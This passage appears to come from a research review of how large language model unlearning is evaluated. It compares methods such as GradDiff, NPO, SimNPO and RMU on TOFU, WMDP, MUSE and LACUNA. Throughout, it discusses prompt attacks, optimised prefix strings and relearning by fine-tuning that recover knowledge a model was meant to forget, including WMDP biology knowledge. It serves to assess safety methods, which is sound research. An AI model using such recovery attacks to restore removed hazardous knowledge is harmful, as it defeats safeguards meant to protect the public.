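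The paper runs its attacks only on the four methods that change the weights, leaving out ICUL and SPUL because they fail the ordinary test on larger forget sets. But the attacks use the 1 percent task, where both methods still pass the usual threshold of 0.05, so the comparison does not show how robust they are.

All four attacked methods pass the forget-quality test but still leak on most prompts. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO are effectively tied, since each percentage is based on 320 replies about only 40 questions and has a margin of error of at least 5 percentage points. RMU leaks about 9 to 12 percentage points more than these three and is hardly distinguishable from the original model.

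The absolute rates are less certain, because the judge sometimes counts wrong answers as leaks and sometimes misses real ones. A human annotator agreed with it on seven of ten replies. In one of the other three, the SimNPO model answered that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored the answer 0.739 for leakage. In another, a correct disclosure scored 0.190, just below the threshold. The judge's scores correlate strongly with ROUGE (0.924), but ROUGE can be wrong in the same way.

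The adversarial wording may also matter less than the headline result suggests. Prompts that were little more than the direct question succeeded 78 to 83 percent of the time, more often than several elaborate prompts. Either the models had never stopped answering, or the judge counts as leaks many replies that a model without the knowledge could also produce.

Attacking a model that never saw the biographies would show which correct answers are just guesses, but the paper reports no attack score for such a model. Its main example of a leak is the SimNPO model's answer that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which could be guessed from the name. Other replies are much harder to explain as guesses. The AltPO model's answer correctly listed the Prix Goncourt among the same author's awards, and the NPO model reproduced a whole sentence about how another author's parents had influenced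 his books.

Translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in only 3 percent of replies. Leaks were measured by word overlap, and none were found in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in one of those scripts would have scored close to zero, so the low figure is weak evidence of forgetting.

### Tests that teach the answer again

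The results above suggest that most unlearning is shallow. But Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some of these tests add the knowledge they then detect in the model.

Their main experiment used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions about authors who had not appeared in any of its training data. Phi-1.5 had no earlier knowledge of these authors to recover, so the gain must have come from patterns in the questions or from practice with the format. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, an evaluator would probably have concluded that the unlearning had failed.

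They found a similar effect with prompts. Putting an optimised string of tokens before each WMDP biology question raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had not undergone unlearning, from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They had developed the string on a copy of the model trained on the test answers. They also estimate that a 100-token string can hold about 1,500 bits, enough in principle for the roughly 1,430 bits needed to specify the correct answers in an earlier attack.

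The second argument is weaker than the first. A string's capacity is only an upper limit on the information it carries, and the earlier attack used fewer than ten questions to find its string, so the string could not have encoded answers to more than a thousand others. A better prompt can also help a model use what it already knows, and the original model in the eleven-attack comparison gained 5 points from prompts.

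Feng and colleagues also show that the results depend on how accuracy is measured. Under a prompt attack, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 53.9 percent when they scored the most likely answer letter, but 26.3 percent when the model had to write its answer. Fine-tuning restored accuracy by letter for both RMU and NPO. Accuracy based on the probabilities of the full answer texts did not recover in the same way, particularly for NPO.

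A method can even seem to work in one answer format and not in another. One test measured how short a prompt could be and still draw the correct answer from Zephyr-7B. When success meant that the right letter was the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, the RMU and NPO models both resisted much better than the original model. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU still reduced the success rate on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to increase it.

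They recommend that evaluators limit and disclose how much information a test supplies, and report leakage in several answer formats. They do not claim that unlearning works, and they cite an experiment in which a model unlearned with RMU went from 29.9 to 62.4 percent accuracy on WMDP biology after training on five examples from the retain set, close to the original model's 64.4. Five harmless examples can hardly teach the answers to hundreds of questions, so retained knowledge explains this result much better than new learning does.

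### Comparing with a model that never knew

Relearning can recover knowledge that an unlearned model kept or teach it anew, and running the same test on a model retrained without that knowledge helps separate the two. If relearning raises the unlearned model's accuracy from 25 to 60 percent and the retrained model's from 30 to 45 percent, only the 15-point difference between their final accuracies is evidence that the unlearned model had kept something.

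Comparing final accuracies is safer than comparing gains. An over-unlearned model starts with lower accuracy than the retrained model, so part of its gain only brings it up to the retrained model's starting point. This may have happened with NPO on MUSE Books.

This control is practical on TOFU and MUSE but usually missing for knowledge learned in pretraining. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes retraining as computationally infeasible in that case.

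An evaluator then has to rely on partial substitutes. One is to train the model on unrelated text. This supplies almost none of the missing facts, so a large recovery is good evidence that the model still had them, though the evaluator should check that the gain doesn't come only from practice with the question format. Another is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten topics and test it on others that share no facts or question patterns with them. Running each test on the original model as well shows how much the retraining raises the score of a model that already has the knowledge.

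By this standard, there is strong evidence that WMDP unlearning is shallow, because single training steps, five harmless examples and unrelated tasks all produced large gains. The evidence from prompt attacks on TOFU will remain much weaker until someone runs the same attacks on a retrained model.

### Rankings at equal utility

None of the three method comparisons above was designed to hold utility equal, but two happen to include methods with similar utility.

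In the eleven-attack comparison, six methods have utilities between 0.59 and 0.65. RMU, RepNoise and RMU+LAT are within about 0.01 of one another, and RMU resisted tampering best of the three, at 57 percent compared with 65 for RepNoise and 64 for RMU+LAT. RMU also did better than RMU+LAT under prompt attacks, so the finding that latent adversarial training does not help still holds when utility is about equal. RMU's lead over RR, ELM and PB&J is less certain because those models kept more utility, and a gentler RMU run might have recovered more of the removed knowledge under attack.

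RR was the most robust of the six methods under prompt attacks, at 28 percent (lower is better), and it kept nearly all of its utility. Its lead over RepNoise (30 percent) could be chance, but its lead over ELM is more convincing, since ELM was at 38 percent with slightly lower utility.

The four methods attacked on TOFU have similar utilities, between 0.484 and 0.500. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO leaked less than RMU, but RMU had also forgotten less before the attack. RMU can do much better on TOFU after a longer search (see the section on tuning), so this ranking may change.

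Two of the more prominent robustness rankings do not hold up when retained capability is also compared. TAR resisted fine-tuning, but the resulting model scored 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench. On Qwen2.5-14B, NPO resisted relearning better than RMU with a similar MMLU score, but the NPO model could no longer solve GSM8K problems. Matching the methods on MMLU alone would have hidden that difference.

Che and colleagues have released 64 of their models, with eight checkpoints per method at different strengths of unlearning. Repeating the attacks on checkpoints with similar utility and WMDP accuracy would give a better-controlled ranking of the methods without any new unlearning runs.

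## Whether newer methods beat well-tuned simple ones

GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with a retain term, won the SemEval contest after careful tuning. Papers that introduce new methods often rank it near the bottom, but many papers run it with little tuning. A fair test would compare a newer forget loss with GradDiff or its KL variant, using the same tuning, the same rule for choosing the final model and the same measure for both.

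### The calibrated results

Wang and colleagues published the first strong challenge to the newer methods. They tuned each loss on TOFU, then mixed every unlearned model with the original so that all had similar extraction strength on the retain set. The table gives extraction strength on the forget set for Llama-2-7B, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 percent task, original answers | 1 percent task, paraphrased answers | 5 percent task, original answers | 5 percent task, paraphrased answers |
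|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.804 | 0.400 | 0.774 | 0.413 |
| GradDiff | 0.029 | 0.186 | 0.339 | 0.317 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 0.052 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.152 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.133 | 0.023 | 0.703 | 0.477 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.239 | 0.251 | 0.550 | 0.350 |
| NPO | 0.254 | 0.170 | 0.110 | 0.278 |
| RMU | 0.509 | 0.354 | 0.403 | 0.388 |

The KL variant beats both newer methods, NPO and RMU, in every column. GradDiff leads on the original answers of the 1 percent task, but NPO does slightly better on the paraphrases and much better on the original answers of the 5 percent task.

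These results use one retain weight per method for all tasks. If each method instead uses the best setting from its own search for each task, the KL variant scores 0.012 on the original answers of the 1 percent task, GradDiff 0.024 and NPO 0.126. On the 5 percent task, NPO does best, with 0.044, against 0.090 for GradDiff and 0.095 for the KL variant. The search covered 18 settings for NPO and 8 for each of the other two, so NPO had more chances to score well by luck.

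Small changes in training can shift scores by more than these gaps. The paper gives the batch size as 16, but the KL variant's forget scores match those from its runs with a batch size of 8. On the 5 percent task, the KL variant scores 0.58 with batches of 4, 0.10 with 8, 0.06 with 12 and 0.52 with 16. It would have been far behind NPO with a batch size of 16, so its 0.015 lead in the table is best treated as a tie.

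RMU's poor result is weak evidence about the method. Before it was mixed with the original model, the RMU model scored zero on both the retain set and the forget set, so the result in the table comes from mixing a broken model with the original. Wang and colleagues searched over RMU's layer and constant but kept its learning rate and retain weight fixed. A longer search has since brought RMU close to the top on TOFU.

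### Excessive and incomplete unlearning

Wang and colleagues argue that gradient ascent and NPO fail for opposite reasons. Before mixing, their models on the 5 percent task had these scores:

| Method | Extraction strength on forget set | Retain score kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 0 | 24 |
| NPO | 0.089 | 60 |

With gradient ascent, extraction strength on the forget set reaches zero early, but the loss keeps falling. The later steps produce no further forgetting that this measure can detect, but they destroy other knowledge. Wang and colleagues call this excessive unlearning. A retain loss limits the damage, so they consider it indispensable.

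With NPO, the gradient weight falls close to zero shortly after the first of five epochs, and the scores then barely change. Wang and colleagues call this incomplete unlearning because some of the forget answers remain extractable. This half of the diagnosis is less certain, since they had no retrained model to compare against and the remaining score of 0.089 may be close to what retraining would leave. The NPO model had also lost 40 percent of its retain score, so its updates did considerable damage before they faded.

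### Simple tricks

If the main problem with gradient ascent is that it goes too far, ordinary training adjustments should help. Wang and colleagues tested several of these adjustments on the KL variant of gradient ascent with Llama-2-7B. Each cell gives extraction strength on the forget set after mixing, then the percentage of the retain score that the model kept.

| Change to the KL variant | 1 percent task | 5 percent task | 10 percent task |
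|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 / 89 | 0.095 / 87 | 0.279 / 94 |
| Best batch size | 0.043 / 87 | 0.059 / 82 | 0.229 / 87 |
| Early stopping | 0.103 / 100 | 0.023 / 96 | 0.216 / 94 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.052 / 89 | 0.141 / 85 | 0.073 / 83 |
| Training on selected tokens only | 0.611 / 95 | 0.354 / 86 | 0.471 / 84 |

Early stopping gives the clearest gain. On the 5 percent task, stopping after two epochs instead of five improves both forgetting and retention. Stopping after three lowers the forget score further, to 0.005, and keeps 91 percent of the retain score. That is better than NPO's best result on this task, though NPO was run without early stopping.

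Temperature scaling divides the model's output scores by a constant, here 2, before turning them into probabilities in the forget loss. This flattens the distribution, which Wang and colleagues say prevents overconfidence and excessive unlearning. It also halves the forget gradient for given probabilities, which gives the retain loss more influence. That probably doesn't explain the whole result, because doubling the retain weight has a similar effect but left the forget score on the 10 percent task at 0.298, compared with 0.073 for temperature scaling. Part of that improvement came from giving up some retention, which fell from 94 to 83 percent.

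Temperature scaling lowered the forget score on paraphrased answers in all three tasks, with the largest drop, from 0.124 to zero, on the 10 percent task. Training on selected tokens did worse than making no change on every task. The method chose tokens by their current loss, which is a poor indicator of whether they carry a fact.

### The case for newer losses

Choosing carefully when to stop makes gradient ascent safer but doesn't change the loss. The argument for newer losses is that they build this restraint into the training objective.

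SimNPO is meant to fix a problem with NPO's use of the original model as a reference. Suppose the original model gives the tokens of one forget answer an average probability of 0.9 and those of another, equally long answer 0.3. If unlearning cuts each average to a third, they become 0.3 and 0.1. NPO now gives both answers the same small weight because each has fallen by the same factor, although the first is still much easier to produce. SimNPO's weights depend only on the current values. With $\beta = 2.5$ and no margin, they are about 0.094 and 0.006, so SimNPO keeps lowering the first answer's probability. Boglioni and colleagues describe the result as more uniform unlearning across data of varying difficulty.

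Lu and colleagues make a broader objection that also covers NPO. A retrained model still assigns different probabilities to different forget answers, depending on how well the retain set explains them. Lowering them all therefore has no correct stopping point and can favour gibberish. In their example, a collapsed model answers a question about a novelist by repeating the word "keen", and this reply has a lower log-likelihood than the retrained model's fluent wrong answer (−1.50 against −1.00). Their classifier, which estimates whose data a reply came from, rates the fluent answer higher. The example is only an illustration, because it scores the replies under the original model, whereas gradient ascent lowers the probability of the true answer under the model in training.

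The best experimental evidence for damping gradient ascent comes from Yüce and colleagues. On TOFU's 10 percent task with Llama-3.2-1B, they compared plain gradient ascent with the damped version used in WGA, which weakens the update for a token as that token becomes unlikely. They also varied which tokens the loss applied to. The net score is again forgetting minus lost retention.

| Tokens that the forget loss targets | Forget loss | Net score |
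|---|---|---|
| All tokens | Damped (WGA) | 41.5 |
| Tokens labelled as carrying the facts | Plain gradient ascent | 39.5 |
| Tokens labelled as carrying the facts | Damped | 86.2 |
| Tokens chosen by ATWU | Plain gradient ascent | 27.2 |
| Tokens chosen by ATWU | Damped | 58.5 |
| Tokens chosen by ATWU | Damped, adjusted for uncertain tokens | 78.1 |

Even with labels for exactly which tokens matter, plain gradient ascent does slightly worse than damped ascent applied to every token. Using both the labels and damping more than doubles the score, so a better loss provides a benefit here that a better choice of tokens cannot replace.

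### Claimed and reproduced gains

JensUn allows the most direct comparison between a claimed gain and a later result. Singh and colleagues tested it on RWKU with Phi-3-Mini, tuning only the learning rate and retain weight of each method. Yüce and colleagues later ran a wider hyperparameter search for every method on the same benchmark and model. The table applies Yüce and colleagues' net score to both sets of results, averaging the two question types in the JensUn paper.

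| Method | Net score in the JensUn paper | Net score after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 56.3 | 49.3 |
| GradDiff | 37.4 | 45.2 |
| SimNPO | 17.5 | 22.1 |
| NPO | 1.3 | 8.5 |

JensUn's lead shrinks from 19 points to 4 over GradDiff, from 39 to 27 over SimNPO, and from 55 to 41 over NPO. The three baselines scored 5 to 8 points higher and JensUn scored 7 lower, so weak baselines explain only part of the change. The two groups also used different judge models, and each result appears to come from a single run, so a 4-point lead is weak evidence that JensUn is better than GradDiff.

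On TOFU's 10 percent task, JensUn led GradDiff by 66 points after retuning, but its answers were very repetitive. Another group therefore reproduced the strong forgetting that Singh and colleagues reported, but reproduced the good answer quality only on RWKU.

SimNPO's results depend on what it is compared with. Against NPO, it led by 20 points on TOFU and 14 on RWKU after retuning. Singh and colleagues also found it ahead on RWKU, but behind on their own set of questions about historical events. In the worst case over paraphrases, SimNPO answered 32 percent of the forget questions and NPO 6 percent, and SimNPO's written answers were also worse. Against GradDiff, SimNPO led by 40 points on TOFU but trailed by 23 on RWKU, so it is hard to call it a general improvement on GradDiff.

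For ATWU, the evidence comes from its developers, who report consistent results on smaller forget sets. Their own figures for TOFU's 1 percent task with Llama-3.2-1B show a different order:

| Method | Net score, 1 percent task |
|---|---|
| DPO (refusal training) | 72.2 |
| NPO | 40.7 |
| SimNPO | 33.7 |
| SatImp | 31.1 |
| ATWU | 29.5 |
| JensUn | 3.5 |
| GradDiff | 0.3 |
| WGA | 0 |

DPO is far ahead here, although it came near the bottom on the 10 percent task with the larger model. Yüce and colleagues acknowledge that a very small forget set may give ATWU too little information to learn which tokens matter. All the methods used settings tuned on the 10 percent task, so this table partly measures how well those settings carry over. DPO's lead over ATWU is large, though differences of a few points mean little with only 40 questions and one run per method.

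### LACUNA

LACUNA, released by Boglioni and colleagues in July 2026, is a useful outside check because the researchers were not promoting their own unlearning method. They taught the 1B and 7B models the email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers of invented people. They trained each group's details into its own random 5 percent of the weights, leaving out a few parts of the model. The forget set covers three groups, so the details to be forgotten lie in a known 15 percent of the weights.

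They tuned every method separately for each model, using people who were not in the final test. Besides SimNPO, they tested AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which first choose which parts of the model to change. AlphaEdit comes from research on editing single facts and is designed to leave other facts unchanged. MemFlex uses gradients to find the parts where the knowledge to forget differs from the knowledge to retain, then updates only those parts.

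GradDiff appears only in a privileged version, OracleGrad, which is given the location of the weights that hold the forget set and changes only those. The figures below are averages over the four kinds of personal detail. Exact memorization is in percent, and lower is better on the forget set.

| Method | Exact memorization of forget set, 1B | Exact memorization of forget set, 7B | Probability of retained answers, 7B (%) | Change in MMLU, 1B (points) | Change in MMLU, 7B (points) |
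|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 56.0 | 31.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 9.6 | 3.0 | 8.6 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| SimNPO | 6.8 | 4.0 | 100 | −2.0 | −27.9 |
| OracleGrad | 2.0 | 3.2 | 99.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 |

On the 7B model, SimNPO causes strong forgetting and preserves the retained answers, but it lowers the MMLU score by 28 points. OracleGrad causes a similar amount of forgetting and preserves almost all of the model's general knowledge. An older loss can therefore match a newer one when something else limits the damage to the model.

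This does not show that ordinary GradDiff would beat SimNPO. OracleGrad uses information that no developer would have, and changing only 15 percent of the weights may protect the model regardless of which weights are chosen. Running GradDiff on a random 15 percent would test whether the choice matters. SimNPO may also have lost partly because of its settings. Its learning rate was more than three times the one that Yüce and colleagues chose for an 8B model, and tuning on questions about invented people may not reveal a loss of general knowledge.

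The editing methods are not a clear alternative. AlphaEdit failed to remove much of the forget set and damaged answers on the retain set. After MemFlex, the 7B model still ranked the right tokens first on the retain set, but gave them very low probability. Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models on other people's details. After this training, models edited with either method output many of the forgotten email addresses. Models unlearned with SimNPO output fewer, and those unlearned with OracleGrad output the fewest.

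### Why published gains shrink

Weak baselines are the easiest cause to see. GradDiff gained 8 points on RWKU from a wider hyperparameter search, and stopping the KL variant earlier removed most of what it had left behind on TOFU's 5 percent task. If a new method's lead is smaller than gains like these, it may be due to tuning.

The choice of measure can also make a method look better. In the calibrated results for the 1 percent task, GradDiff beats NPO by a large margin on the original answers but trails it slightly on paraphrases. In the eight-model ranking by Dorna and colleagues, GradDiff moves from last to first when the score excludes privacy.

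Testing on only one benchmark misses reversals such as the one between SimNPO and GradDiff. Results can also reverse within one benchmark, as they do for DPO and ATWU on two sizes of forget set. Developers also tend to publish the setting in which their method does well, so some decline in later tests is likely even when they tested the baselines fairly.

### Gains that others have reproduced

Adding a retain term to gradient ascent is one of the oldest improvements and the most widely reproduced. Among newer ideas, damping the forget loss as the answer becomes unlikely has the broadest support. WGA, which does this, beat GradDiff by 40 points on TOFU's 10 percent task and by 7 on RWKU in the retuned comparison. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it also retained more than GradDiff on WMDP and both halves of MUSE. The exception is the 1 percent task above, where neither method achieved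 anything.

SimNPO has outperformed NPO in several groups' experiments, though not on the historical questions or MUSE News. RMU has also outperformed both on WMDP in several comparisons that use their ordinary losses, though its advantage depends on the model and on careful settings. ATWU and DareU have large published leads over GradDiff, but those results come from their own developers, and neither should count as a reproduced improvement until another group has tuned and tested it.
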